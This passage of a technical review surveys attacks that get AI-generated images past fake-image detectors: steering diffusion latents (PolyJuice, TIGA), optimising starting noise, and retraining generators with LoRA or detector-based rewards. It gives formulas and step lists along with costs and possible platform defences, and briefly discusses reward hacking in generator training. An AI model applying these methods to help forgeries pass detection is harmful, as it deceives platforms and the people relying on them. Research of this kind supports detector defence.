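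Li and colleagues also asked 100 people which of three altered images, one from their method and one from each of two pixel attacks, looked most like the original. All 10,000 answers favoured their method. But the pixel attacks could change each colour value by up to 30% of its range, nearly ten times the common budget of 8/255, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage. Their method also visibly distorted the faces when it took too many steps or the steps were too large.

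In diffusion models, the starting noise is the counterpart to these inputs. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) kept Stable Diffusion and the prompt fixed and optimised only this noise. They found images that passed as real for all 1,000 prompts they tried, then used those images to train detectors.

### Steering with nothing but labels

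All three of these input attacks need the target detector's gradients, which a platform would normally keep secret. Dehdashtian, Morshed and colleagues (2025), in *PolyJuice Makes It Real*, showed that the detector's labels can be enough. Their method, PolyJuice, uses the fact that a detector's mistakes are not spread evenly. The latents of the images it misses differ, on average, from the latents of those it catches. An attacker who can measure that difference can push new images in the same direction:

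1. Generate images from a large set of captions and submit each one to the detector. Keep 20,000 that it catches and 20,000 that it misses.
2. For each denoising step $t$, add to the latents of these images the amount of noise a latent would contain at that step.
3. Find the direction $\delta_t$ in which the noisy latents of missed and caught images differ most consistently.
4. When generating a new image, add a multiple of $\delta_t$ to the latent during some of the steps:

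$$z_t' = z_t + \lambda_t \delta_t.$$

The number $\lambda_t$ sets the strength of the push.

Step 3 uses supervised principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. For image latents, these might reflect whether a picture is bright or dark, or shows a beach or a kitchen, and they may have nothing to do with the detector. The supervised version looks for the directions that depend most strongly on a label, in this case "caught" or "missed". It solves

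$$\max_{U^\top U = I}\; \mathrm{Tr}\big(U^\top Z H K_Y H Z^\top U\big),$$

where the columns of $Z$ are the latents, $H$ subtracts their average, $K_Y$ encodes which images share a label, and the columns of $U$ are the directions sought.

With only two labels, this has a simple solution. The matrix $Z H K_Y H Z^\top$ has just one direction with a nonzero eigenvalue, and it is the difference between the two group averages:

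$$\delta_t \;\propto\; \bar z_t^{\text{ missed}} - \bar z_t^{\text{ caught}}.$$

PolyJuice therefore moves each new latent along the line from the average caught image to the average missed one. The calculation needs no gradients, and the direction is the same for every prompt. If the images the detector misses form several clusters, a single line will fit them badly. Dehdashtian and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may not always be linear.

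The PolyJuice experiments used three generators: Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX-dev, and FLUX-schnell, a fast version that takes only four denoising steps. The two main target detectors were UnivCLIP, which the paper calls UFD, and RINE, which also uses features from the intermediate layers of a pretrained network. Each test used 1,000 captions that had not helped to find the directions. The table shows the percentage of all fakes that passed as real.

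| Generator and image width | UnivCLIP, unsteered | UnivCLIP, steered | RINE, unsteered | RINE, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 256 pixels | 12.8 | 80.6 | 15.3 | 99.7 |
| FLUX-dev, 256 pixels | 67.6 | 96.3 | 52.4 | 81.2 |
| FLUX-schnell, 256 pixels | 61.7 | 83.4 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 1,024 pixels | 59.3 | 93.3 | 51.0 | 99.8 |
| FLUX-dev, 1,024 pixels | 75.6 | 98.4 | 82.4 | 94.9 |
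| FLUX-schnell, 1,024 pixels | 72.1 | 84.0 | 69.8 | 95.6 |

PolyJuice's effect is clearest on the small Stable Diffusion images, because both detectors caught most of them before the attack. PolyJuice contributed much less to the equally alarming FLUX figures, because between 45% and 84% of FLUX images passed without steering across all the image sizes tested.

Part of that failure came from badly set thresholds. When Dehdashtian and colleagues recalibrated RINE for FLUX-dev alone, the share of unsteered images that passed fell from 52.4% to 21.8%. They then collected new labels, recomputed the directions and got 86.6% of steered images past the recalibrated detector. FLUX-schnell was harder to steer, and its pass rate against a recalibrated RINE rose only from 20.5% to 29.3%, perhaps because four denoising steps leave little room to intervene.

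With steering, between 62.1% and 100% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's images also passed four other detectors, compared with 5.5% to 43.3% without it. PolyJuice did better than a gradient attack transferred from a surrogate. Dehdashtian and colleagues trained a surrogate to copy RINE's outputs and used it to guide the denoising steps. Every attacked image fooled the surrogate, but at best 32.1% of the Stable Diffusion images fooled RINE, compared with 99.7% for PolyJuice. With FLUX-dev the gap was much smaller, at 70.1% for the gradient attack and 81.2% for PolyJuice.

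The table's comparison with unsteered images probably favours PolyJuice. PolyJuice is allowed several attempts per caption to find how strongly to steer and during which steps, and most of its successful attacks appeared within about ten attempts. The unsteered generator seems to have had one attempt per caption. Ten independent attempts, each with a 15.3% chance of success, would produce at least one success 81% of the time. Attempts with the same caption are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but some of the rise from 15.3% to 99.7% may come from repeated attempts. A fair baseline would give the unsteered generator the same number of attempts with different starting noise.

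Steered images that fooled RINE tended to be darker than their unsteered versions, and those that fooled UnivCLIP had warmer colours. A cartoon of wild animals passed UnivCLIP once its tones were warmer, even though it was clearly not a photograph. This fits Hao and Ying's claim that lighting affects detectors, although the detectors they tested were fooled by very bright images rather than dark ones. Steering also changed the fine detail, bringing the images' average frequency spectrum closer to that of photographs.

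*Pulling The REINS* (2026) supports this account. It adapted PolyJuice to try to steer video generators away from unsafe content. The steering changed low-level statistics but not what the video showed, and stronger steering ruined the video. This makes the technique a poor safety filter but suits a forger, who wants to remove the traces of generation while keeping the subject.

PolyJuice can also save computation by finding its directions on small images. Dehdashtian and colleagues computed them at 256 by 256 pixels, enlarged them by interpolation and applied them to larger images. At 512 by 512 pixels, the enlarged directions got 99.6% of Stable Diffusion images past RINE, compared with 77.6% for directions computed at that size. The researchers attribute the difference to estimation error, which grows with the number of values to estimate.

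### Correcting the course during generation

PolyJuice fixes its direction before generation starts, whereas TIGA, by Du and colleagues, computes a new direction for each image as it forms. The attacker can see the target detector's scores and has full access to three surrogate detectors.

The search uses surrogates because exploring the latent at random is very inefficient. The latent has 12,288 values, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the best one, and a typical random step makes less than 1% of the progress of an equally long step in the best direction. The surrogates' gradients narrow the search, and the target's scores then correct it.

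Detectors can't judge a half-denoised latent, so TIGA first predicts where the image is heading. It treats the current latent $z_t$ as a mixture of a clean latent $\hat z_0$ and the network's noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$, and solves for the clean part:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon.$$

The value $\alpha_t$ describes how much of the latent is image and how much is noise at that step. Decoding $\hat z_0$ gives the detectors a preview of the finished picture to score.

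TIGA averages the surrogates' outputs and computes the direction in which the preview would look more real to them. It mixes this direction with random ones perpendicular to it, which produces a set of trial directions $u_k$ that all lean the same way but differ in detail. For each, it queries the target twice, once with the preview moved slightly forwards along $u_k$ and once with it moved equally far backwards:

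$$\phi_k = \frac{D\big(\hat z_0+\rho u_k\big) - D\big(\hat z_0-\rho u_k\big)}{2\rho}.$$

Here $D$ is the target's estimated probability that the decoded image is real, and $\rho$ is the size of the trial step. Moving along $u_k$ raises $D$ if $\phi_k$ is positive; if it is negative, the surrogates' direction was wrong for this target and TIGA moves the opposite way. The average of the $u_k$, weighted by $\phi_k$, gives the direction for this step. TIGA blends it with the directions from earlier steps so that one unreliable estimate doesn't move the image in the wrong direction.

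TIGA then adds the change to the latent that goes into the next denoising step, rather than to the preview, which the generator discards and remakes each time. The change is largest early on, when the latent is mostly noise, and shrinks towards zero as the image becomes clear. The remaining steps denoise the altered latent as usual, producing a coherent face. TIGA also weakens the fine-grained part of each change, which could otherwise show up as speckle, and removes the overall shift in each channel, which could tint the picture.

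Du and colleagues tested this on four detectors, two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. All four had been over 95% accurate on held-out images. The researchers used each detector in turn as the target, with the other three as surrogates. TIGA made every image that the target had identified as generated pass as real.

Some older attacks came close to that success rate. R²BA, the post-processing attack, reached 99.6% on the same faces, and two other query attacks reached 99.9% and 97.1%. The attacks differed more in image quality, which Du and colleagues measured with BRISQUE, a score that estimates visible distortion without needing an original. Lower scores are better. TIGA averaged 20.24 and R²BA 24.89, while the other two averaged 64.34 and 35.38. BRISQUE doesn't measure whether a picture has kept its content, and TIGA's faces sometimes had a different hair colour or skin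 tone from the unattacked version, though that hardly matters to a forger who only needs a plausible face.

Two features of the test favoured TIGA. It had 1,000 queries per image and three surrogates. R²BA and the other query attacks had the same number of queries but no surrogates, and the gradient attacks had one surrogate but no queries. Du and colleagues had also tuned all four detectors on images from the generator under attack, so the surrogates probably predicted the target's behaviour better than an outsider's would.

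Querying the target for its scores helped TIGA more than the surrogates did, both in getting past the detector and in keeping the image clean. Without the surrogates, TIGA still succeeded 93.5% of the time on average, though only 82.5% against one of the transformers. Without the queries, success fell to 82.8% and the average BRISQUE rose to 52.50, with broad colour shifts across the faces.

All of these images are faces from one generator, which takes a text description and a map of where the facial features go. Du and colleagues leave other subjects and generators to future work, but they did test the faces on unfamiliar detectors and after compression.

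### What each attack needs

These attacks can be compared directly by what they require, but not by their success rates, because the generators, detectors and measures all differ.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What they need from the detector | Where the generator can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and Ying | The prompt | A score for each attempt | On a hosted service |
| Carlini and Farid | One low-level input, shared by all faces | Gradients, until the input is found | On the attacker's machine |
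| Li and colleagues | The latent or noise inputs of each face | Gradients for every image | On the attacker's machine |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | The latent during sampling, in a fixed direction | At least 40,000 labels, then a few per image | On the attacker's machine |
| Du and colleagues | The latent during sampling, in a direction found for each image | About 1,000 scores per image, plus gradients from surrogates | On the attacker's machine |

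The 40,000 labels are a minimum, because PolyJuice needs equal numbers of caught and missed images and a good detector misses few. If RINE misses 15.3% of Stable Diffusion images, an attacker must submit about 131,000 images to find 20,000 misses. TIGA would use that many queries on 131 faces. PolyJuice therefore takes many queries for a single forgery but few per image for thousands, as long as the detector stays the same. After an update, the attacker may have to collect the labels again, as Dehdashtian and colleagues did for their recalibrated detectors.

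The prompt search needs the least technical access, and an attacker can reuse a promising phrase without consulting the detector again. Hao and Ying did not measure how often a successful prompt works again with new starting noise, so the value of such a phrase is uncertain.

A platform can make some of these attacks harder by returning a label instead of a score. TIGA's paired queries would then usually return the same label twice, which gives the attacker no information unless the image is very close to the threshold. The prompt search would have only passes and failures to work from, which would make it slow against a detector that catches nearly everything. PolyJuice would be unaffected because it never uses the scores. Stopping it would require limiting how many images an attacker can submit.

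## What happens when the generator itself is retrained against a detector?

Retraining a generator against a detector changes the generator's weights. If it works, ordinary prompts and random noise produce images that evade the detector, so the attacker does not have to intervene for every image, as they would when steering an unchanged generator.

### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Few people can afford to train an image generator from scratch, but many can fine-tune an existing one by continuing its training with new images or a new objective. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. For Stable Diffusion, this requires high-end hardware if the new dataset is large, and it produces a file of several gigabytes.

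Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a much cheaper method that engineers first developed for language models. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them:

$$W' = W + s\,BA.$$

Here $W$ is a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $s$ sets the strength of the correction. Keeping $r$ small reduces how many numbers training has to adjust. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and columns and $r$ is 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. In Stable Diffusion, the corrections usually go into the layers that relate the image to the prompt. Training can run on a consumer graphics card and produces a file of a few megabytes. Anyone with the original generator can add this file to it.

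In 2024, Abdullah and colleagues counted more than 3,000 customised versions of Stable Diffusion on the sharing sites CivitAI and Hugging Face. Many more models have been shared since. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) cites a study of 221,304 model assets on CivitAI alone.

### Customised generators that nobody built to evade

People who customise Stable Diffusion mostly want better-looking pictures. Abdullah and colleagues tested whether their changes also affect detection, using 16 user-made versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, eight made with LoRA and eight with full fine-tuning. Some adjusted brightness, sharpness or skin texture, and others aimed for a more photographic look. The researchers first trained seven detectors on real images and on fakes from Realistic Vision, another customised version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then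 generated 1,000 images with each of the 16 models.

All seven detectors lost recall, with average relative losses between 19.69% and 53.92%. The largest loss would reduce a recall of 90% to about 41%. UnivCLIP lost 42.66% on average with the LoRA models and at most 28.87% with any of the fully fine-tuned ones. The images matched their prompts about as well as Realistic Vision's did and were of similar quality, so bad or off-topic images don't explain the losses. The frequency method probably held up best because the customised models left much the same spectral artifacts as Realistic Vision.

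These losses don't isolate the effect of customisation, because the detectors had learned from the fakes of a single generator and might have struggled with any other. In *Organic or Diffused* (2024), a study of AI-generated art, the commercial detectors Hive and Optic caught every image from CivitAI models fine-tuned from SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. They did worst on Adobe's Firefly, where Hive labelled 6 of 70 images as human art. The researchers suspect that the detectors' makers had few Firefly images to train on. Customisation therefore seems to be a problem mainly for detectors trained on a narrow range of generators.

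### Adding a detector to the training objective

An attacker who wants evasive images can put a detector into the training objective. Let $G_\theta(z,y)$ be the image that a generator with weights $\theta$ makes from noise $z$ and prompt $y$, and let $f$ be the detector's estimated probability that an image is fake. The attacker looks for a change in the weights, $\Delta$, that solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,y}\Big[-\log\big(1-f(G_{\theta+\Delta}(z,y))\big) + \lambda\, \big\|\gamma(G_{\theta+\Delta}(z,y)) - \gamma(x_{\text{ref}})\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

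The first term is small when the detector scores the image as real. The second preserves image quality by comparing the image with a reference image $x_{\text{ref}}$. It compares features $\gamma$ extracted by a neural network, so individual pixels can change. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Gradients run from the detector back through the image to the generator's weights.

The second term matters because some ways of lowering a detector's score ruin the picture. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) used this objective to retrain Stable Diffusion with LoRA so that it would produce difficult training images for detectors. When they left out the second term, the images looked worse and matched their prompts less well.

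### Retraining a face generator without querying the target

Abdullah and colleagues' second experiment applied a version of this objective to StyleCLIP, which uses StyleGAN2 to edit a face according to a text prompt. They started from 1,000 fake faces and gave each a random instruction from a list of eight, such as "a face with lipstick" or "a smiling face". While StyleCLIP made the edit, the attack updated StyleGAN2's weights for a fixed number of rounds, each time to make a surrogate detector rate the edited face as more real. The reference image was the face before editing. The attack ran separately for each face, so it produced a slightly different generator each time rather than a single evasive one.

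The researchers built three surrogate detectors, each by adding a classifier to a large pretrained image network. EfficientNet and ViT were pretrained on 14 million images, and CLIP-ResNet on 400 million image–text pairs. The attack never queried the eight target detectors.

CLIP-ResNet was the most effective surrogate against all eight. The table gives the results with this surrogate, and the last column is calculated from the previous two.

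| Detector | What it relies on | Recall before (%) | Relative loss (%) | Recall after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | Frequency spectrum | 99.6 | 88.35 | 11.6 |
| DE-FAKE | CLIP features of the image and an automatic caption | 78.8 | 80.04 | 15.7 |
| MesoNet | Mid-scale patterns, convolutional | 99.5 | 76.08 | 23.8 |
| Resynthesis | Errors in restoring a degraded image | 98.7 | 73.96 | 25.7 |
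| CNN-F (Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues) | Local artifacts, convolutional | 97.1 | 70.85 | 28.3 |
| Gram-Net | Texture statistics, convolutional | 99.6 | 47.20 | 52.6 |
| Patch-Forensics | Small patches, convolutional | 91.3 | 40.96 | 53.9 |
| UnivCLIP | CLIP features of the image | 92.2 | 12.47 | 80.7 |

With the two smaller surrogates, UnivCLIP lost less than 5% of its recall, while the frequency method still lost more than half. UnivCLIP's resistance is notable because the strongest surrogate was also a CLIP network with a simple classifier on top, though with a different architecture. DE-FAKE also uses CLIP but did far worse, and Abdullah and colleagues suspect that its use of captions caused this.

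The frequency method had performed best on the customised models but did worst here. Averaged over 1,000 images, the spectrum of the attacked faces resembled that of real photographs, without the artifacts visible in ordinary StyleGAN2 faces. The surrogates were trained on pixels and used no frequency features, but a regular trace in the spectrum is also a faint regular pattern in the pixels. A network can learn that pattern without computing a spectrum, and an attack that removes the pattern to fool the network also removes the trace from the spectrum. This is an inference from the result, but it would explain why an attacker does not need to know which kind of trace the target detector uses.

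The attack made little visible change beyond what the prompt had asked for. Compared with faces edited by the unmodified StyleCLIP, one attacked face had a lighter skin tone, another had green eyes, and several showed no difference the researchers could name. The attacked images also matched their prompts as well as the unattacked ones did. The strongest attack, which used CLIP-ResNet as the surrogate, shifted the images as a set further from the unattacked ones than attacks using the other two surrogates.

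The losses are hard to attribute for two reasons. The baseline recall comes from unedited StyleGAN2 faces, so the losses include any effect that StyleCLIP's editing has without an attack. The surrogates also learned from different images drawn from the same two sources as the targets' training data, StyleGAN2 faces and a public collection of portraits. An attacker who had to guess those sources might do worse. But the defenders trained on the attacker's own generator, an advantage that a platform can't count on.

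### Training part of a diffusion model for evasion

The Adversarial Diffusion Model, which Wang, Li and colleagues published in 2026, extends retraining to diffusion models. Du and colleagues describe it as adding a second denoising network, trained to search for latents that detectors are sensitive to. It generates evasive images without needing an existing fake to alter.

According to Du and colleagues, this training ties the generator to the detectors used in it. The added network learns which changes lower those detectors' scores, and its weights then stay fixed. If a platform updates its detector or uses one that relies on other traces, the generator can't adapt until someone retrains it. TIGA, Du and colleagues' own attack, adjusts to the current target by querying it while each image forms. They therefore had a reason to stress this weakness in a rival method, the Adversarial Diffusion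 Model. They didn't include that model in their experiments, so their account doesn't show how much less often it evades unfamiliar detectors.

### Detector scores as a reward for realism

A generator can also learn to evade detectors when its developers only want better pictures. In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the smooth skin and oily shine that make many generated portraits look artificial. Earlier projects had trained generators on human preferences, but people often prefer an attractive picture to a realistic one. Ye and colleagues instead chose detector scores as a measure of realism that needed no human judges.

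The system has two parts: a language model that expands a short prompt into a detailed one, and FLUX-dev with LoRA layers. Both are trained with reinforcement learning, which tries several outputs and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each image receives three scores. Forensic-Chat, a detector built on a vision-language model, checks for visible flaws such as greasy skin or malformed hands. OmniAID checks for hidden traces such as abnormal noise. A third model checks that the image matches the prompt, because the generator could otherwise raise its realism scores by ignoring difficult requests.

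The three scores have different scales, so training compares each image with the others in its batch:

$$A(I_i) = \sum_{k} \frac{r_i^k - \text{mean}(r^k)}{\text{std}(r^k)}.$$

Here $r_i^k$ is image $i$'s score on measure $k$. If $A$ is positive, the image did better than average, and training makes the choices that produced it more likely.

Ye and colleagues first trained the language model while keeping FLUX-dev frozen. The language model learned to add scene details, natural imperfections and phrases suggesting a phone camera to prompts, so this stage resembled an automated version of Hao and Ying's prompt search. They then trained the LoRA layers while keeping the language model frozen. They had the detectors score only fully denoised images because the detectors had never been trained on partly denoised ones.

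This method doesn't need the detectors' gradients. Ye and colleagues ran their detectors themselves, but a detector that returns only scores could in principle provide the reward if it allowed enough queries.

They tested the result on 1,000 prompts with the two detectors used in training and two others: Effort, a specialised detector, and GPT-5, which they told to look for common visible flaws. Each score is the average probability that an image is real, multiplied by 100.

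| Detector | Used in training? | FLUX-dev | After retraining | With rewritten prompts as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | Yes | 40.91 | 70.59 | 80.84 |
| OmniAID | Yes | 21.32 | 37.85 | 47.20 |
| Effort | No | 14.85 | 31.71 | 38.35 |
| GPT-5 | No | 43.03 | 92.79 | 96.73 |

Ye and colleagues take the gains on Effort and GPT-5 as evidence that the generator became more realistic in general and didn't just learn the quirks of two detectors, a failure known as reward hacking. The evidence is strong for visible flaws, which GPT-5 almost stopped finding, but weaker for hidden traces, because Effort's average stayed well below 50 even with rewritten prompts. An average probability also doesn't show how many images would pass at a given threshold.

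In paired comparisons, GPT-5 chose the retrained generator's image over a real photograph 43% of the time, up from 13% for FLUX-dev. GPT-5 also judged the results in the last row of the table, so the two findings are not independent.

### Evasion as a by-product of quality training

Other developers have adopted similar goals. *Z-Image* (2025), the technical report for an image generator, describes a reward model that scores "AI-Content Detection perception" alongside aesthetics and how well the image follows instructions. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) counts freedom from "AI-generated" artifacts as part of realism, but human raters judge it.

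Higher-quality images are not always harder to detect. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Are High-Quality AI-Generated Images More Difficult for Models to Detect?*, found that images with higher scores from models of human preference tended to be easier to detect. Images from short prompts scored higher and were easier to detect, which conflicts with the earlier finding in *Human vs. AI* that detectors did better on long prompts. *REALIS* (2026) compared seven strong generators and found no simple relation between quality and detectability. Detectors had an average AUC of 0.83 on the generator ranked first for quality and 0.61 on the one ranked fourth.

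*MiraGe* (2025) reports the opposite pattern to Xiao and colleagues. Its detector's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 93.5% as image quality rose. But the comparison covers only three generators, and *MiraGe* measured quality by how well images matched their prompts, not by how realistic they looked.

The RealGen experiments help reconcile these findings because they applied different rewards to the same generator. Training FLUX-dev on either of two common preference scores lowered its average score on Effort from 14.85 to 12.75 or 11.46, so the images became slightly easier to detect. Training it on detector scores raised the average to 31.71. SRPO and FLUX-Krea, which other developers had tuned for realism using human preferences or hand-picked images, scored 24.73 and 18.42. Detectability therefore depends more on what developers reward than on how good the pictures look, and evasion becomes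 a likely by-product when they reward the absence of the traces that detectors use.

If that kind of training becomes standard, someone could get an image past a detector without attacking it or even knowing it exists. Advertisers, hobbyists and forgers would then all upload images that evade detection, so a platform couldn't treat evasion as a sign of bad intent. Publishing a good detector would also give developers a new reward to train on.

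If the retrained generator were public, defenders could generate as many images as they liked and train on them, which they could not do against a secret attack. Broader training data has already helped with another change that was not intended to evade detection, the arrival of image generators built on multimodal language models. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found that existing detectors performed differently on these generators' images than on those from diffusion models, and that fine-tuning on images from seven generators of both kinds made detection more reliable.

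### What retraining costs compared with steering

Abdullah and colleagues' attack took 39 seconds per image on a rented graphics processor that cost $1.10 an hour, or about 840 images for $10. It updates the generator's weights afresh for every face, so, as with a steering attack, the cost per image doesn't fall as the attacker makes more. Because it trains against a surrogate detector, it sends the target no queries until the finished image is uploaded. TIGA sends the target about 1,000 queries per image, which a platform could notice or limit.

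After a generator has been retrained, each further image takes no more computation than usual, apart from any rewriting of the prompt. Cao and colleagues used about 25 processor-hours to retrain Stable Diffusion 1.4 and produce 20,000 images along the way. Generating that many images normally would have taken about 20 hours, so the retraining added less than a second per image. RealGen needed more equipment, running on eight H200 processors for about 230 training steps.

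Retraining a generator requires its weights, so only the operator of a hosted service can retrain the model behind it. The prompt search is the only steering attack that anyone else can use on such a service.

People who couldn't carry out an attack themselves can still use a retrained generator. One person can train a LoRA file against a detector and share it, and anyone who downloads it can use it with an ordinary prompt. According to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, sharing sites still rely heavily on uploaders' descriptions, tags and sample images to moderate LoRA files. A file trained to evade detectors could therefore be listed among the many advertised as making skin more realistic, and some users might not know that it does anything else.

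## Why do generator-made evasive images stay realistic without a limit on pixel changes?

Steering or retraining a generator can change every pixel of an image by any amount, yet most published examples of the resulting evasive images still look like ordinary generated pictures. Du and colleagues, who built TIGA, and Zhou and colleagues, who evaded detectors by optimising Stable Diffusion's starting noise, explain this in much the same way:

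1. A perturbation budget limits the size of a change, not its plausibility.
2. A trained generator mostly outputs plausible images.
3. A search confined to the generator's outputs therefore mostly finds plausible images, and doesn't need a budget.

Images altered within the same pixel budget can differ widely in realism. Du and colleagues gave six pixel attacks a budget of 16/255, and the average BRISQUE score, where higher is worse, ranged from 24.89 for R²BA to 101.82 for an attack that takes a single full-sized step along the gradient. Large changes can also leave an image realistic. Moving a portrait three pixels to the left changes many colour values by far more than 16 steps, but the portrait remains just as believable. A very small budget does protect realism, because nobody can see a change of one step in 255, but other things can protect it too.

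The images a generator can make can be thought of as a manifold, a thin curved surface inside a much larger space. A 512-by-512 image has 786,432 colour values, which fix one point in a space with that many dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like television static. The manifold is like a crumpled sheet of paper hanging in a room, where a position in the room takes three numbers but a position on the paper takes only two. An input perturbation usually moves the image off the paper, so it has to stay small to keep the image realistic. A generator-side search moves along the paper, so it can change the pixels a great deal and still produce a realistic image.

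In Du and colleagues' face generator, 12,288 numbers fix a position on the sheet of images it can make. At any point, the sheet therefore extends in at most 12,288 of the 786,432 possible directions, so on average at least 63/64 of the squared length of a random pixel change points off the sheet. An attacker's change isn't random, but an ordinary pixel attack does nothing to keep the image near the sheet.

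Zhou and colleagues call images that a generator can produce "on-manifold". In their side-by-side examples, attacks that were allowed larger pixel changes left a noisy texture, while changes to the generator's starting noise altered pose, lighting or background detail.

### How later denoising steps smooth an early change

TIGA and PolyJuice add a change to a half-denoised latent, which could push the latent away from anything the generator would normally produce. The remaining denoising steps can correct for this. Suppose an attacker adds $\Delta$ to the latent $z_t$, and the network's noise estimate shifts by $\eta$ in response. The predicted clean latent then changes by

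$$\frac{\Delta - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\eta}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},$$

where $\alpha_t$ again describes how much of the latent is image at that step. If the new noise estimate absorbs all of $\Delta$, the two terms in the numerator cancel and the predicted picture stays the same. If it absorbs none, $\eta$ is zero and the whole change passes into the picture.

A well-trained network should remove speckle, because it learned to do so, but keep a change that resembles a feature of real pictures, such as darker hair. Each remaining step filters the latent again in the same way.

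An early change is made before the picture's broad features are set and passes through many later steps, so it tends to survive as a coarse feature. A late change passes through few steps and can end up as visible texture. TIGA therefore makes its largest changes early, and Du and colleagues credit the later steps for the smooth skin and hair in its faces.

Ablation tests of TIGA suggest that denoising only partly explains its image quality. Without the filter that weakens the fine-grained part of each change, TIGA's average BRISQUE score worsened from 20.24 to 25.41, about level with R²BA. TIGA's advantage in image quality over the best pixel attack therefore depends on this filter as well as on where it makes the change.

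### When generators produce implausible images

A generator is reliable only for inputs similar to those it was trained on. Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts from 16,384 random numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The vector of these numbers has a length close to $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$, and almost every random draw has a length between 126 and 130. The generator can also produce an image from a vector of zeros, but it was not trained on such inputs, so there is little reason to expect the image to look plausible.

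Generators mostly output plausible images when given their usual inputs, but some earlier attacks strayed too far from those inputs. Li and colleagues' StyleGAN faces became visibly distorted when the search took too many steps, and strong steering with an adapted PolyJuice ruined videos.

Zhou and colleagues' search stayed close to the generator's usual inputs, although they set no limit on distance. For the prompt "a photo of a cat", they tried 200 random starting points and found an evasive image from 164 of them within 50 small steps. When they plotted the original and altered noise together, the two groups were thoroughly mixed, and they concluded that the successful changes were relatively small. The search ended before it spoiled the picture. This depends partly on the detector, because one that was harder to fool would require a longer search, which would be more likely to spoil the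 picture.

Retraining weakens the argument further because it changes which images the generator can produce. Cao and colleagues needed a perceptual term, the part of their training objective that preserves image quality, to keep their retrained generator's images realistic. They tested its effect with HPSv3, a model that predicts how people would rate an image's quality and match to its prompt. The images averaged 4.37 at the weight they chose for the term, 2.52 at a quarter of that weight, and 0.01 without the term.

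All of those images came from a generator whose original weights were frozen, with only a low-rank correction added. Freezing the weights and keeping the correction low-rank did not preserve quality without the perceptual term. Making the correction smaller didn't help either. With the term in place, the smallest correction scored 3.01, while the three larger ones scored between 4.15 and 4.37.

### Training on a measure of quality can also go wrong

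If an attacker rewards realism during training, reward hacking can raise the score while the pictures get worse. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several common rewards and examined how its pictures changed.

Each reward affected the images differently. HPS, an earlier model of human preference, produced vivid, oversaturated colours. Rewards for matching the prompt produced simple scenes centred on one object, and scores for aesthetic quality fell. All the rewards also led to structural errors, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with a reward for containing the requested objects only partly solved the problem.

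To find out why the rewards allowed this, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing such errors. A useful reward should score the clean image higher. Counting ties as half, HPS did so in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, and a model of aesthetic quality did so in 42%. ImageReward, another preference model, did best of the existing rewards, at 68%. The researchers also built a new reward specifically to spot these errors, using about 200 labelled images, and it reached 80%. Adding it to HPS during training raised the realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, although the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

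These rewards measured preference and prompt matching, not evasion, so the results don't show how often a generator trained against a detector would produce the same errors. But a detector is also an imperfect measure of realism. If it relies on fine texture, for instance, a portrait with six fingers on one hand can be just as hard to detect as a normal one.

### The limits inside "unconstrained" attacks

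Researchers often call generator-side attacks "unrestricted", meaning that they set no limit on pixel changes. Most of these attacks still have other limits, some deliberate and some a side effect of how the search works.

| Attack | Generator's original weights | Limit on the size of the change | Other protection for the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (TIGA) | Frozen | Caps each change and keeps the altered latent within a fixed range | Weakens fine detail, removes overall colour shifts, and makes later changes smaller |
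| Dehdashtian and colleagues (PolyJuice) | Frozen | No fixed cap; a search picks the strength and the steps | None |
| Zhou and colleagues (starting noise) | Frozen | None, but the search stops as soon as the image passes | Keeps the prompt fixed |
| Cao and colleagues (retraining) | Frozen, with a low-rank correction added | No cap on pixels or latents | Perceptual term in the objective |

TIGA has the most safeguards, though its stated objective contains only the detector's score. Du and colleagues deliberately left out a penalty for poor quality and instead protected quality through the way TIGA changes the latent. Abdullah and colleagues' attack on StyleCLIP updates the generator's weights directly. To keep images realistic, it relies on a fixed number of rounds and a perceptual term like the one Cao and colleagues use.

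Zhou and colleagues' attack comes closest to having no limits, with neither a cap on changes nor an image-quality term. PolyJuice is also close, since Dehdashtian and colleagues don't enforce realism, though they report that most of the images look realistic. In the successful attacks on FLUX-dev, they found that most used weak steering, largely in the middle of denoising, and that strong steering appeared only over short stretches. The total amount of steering therefore stayed moderate, even though no rule required it.

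These two attacks are the best evidence for the manifold argument, because they had little else to keep their images realistic. TIGA's images support the weaker claim that trajectory changes and several safeguards work well together.

### Looking real, staying the same and keeping the meaning

Papers often say that an attack "preserves quality", which can mean that the image looks real, that it is still the same picture, or that it still shows what the prompt asked for.

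When TIGA shifted hair colour or skin tone, the altered face could look just as real, but it was no longer the same picture. Whether it kept the intended meaning depends on the text description. Changing blond hair to brown is consistent with a description that specified only an age and a beard, but if the description asked for blond hair, the attack has failed to produce the requested image.

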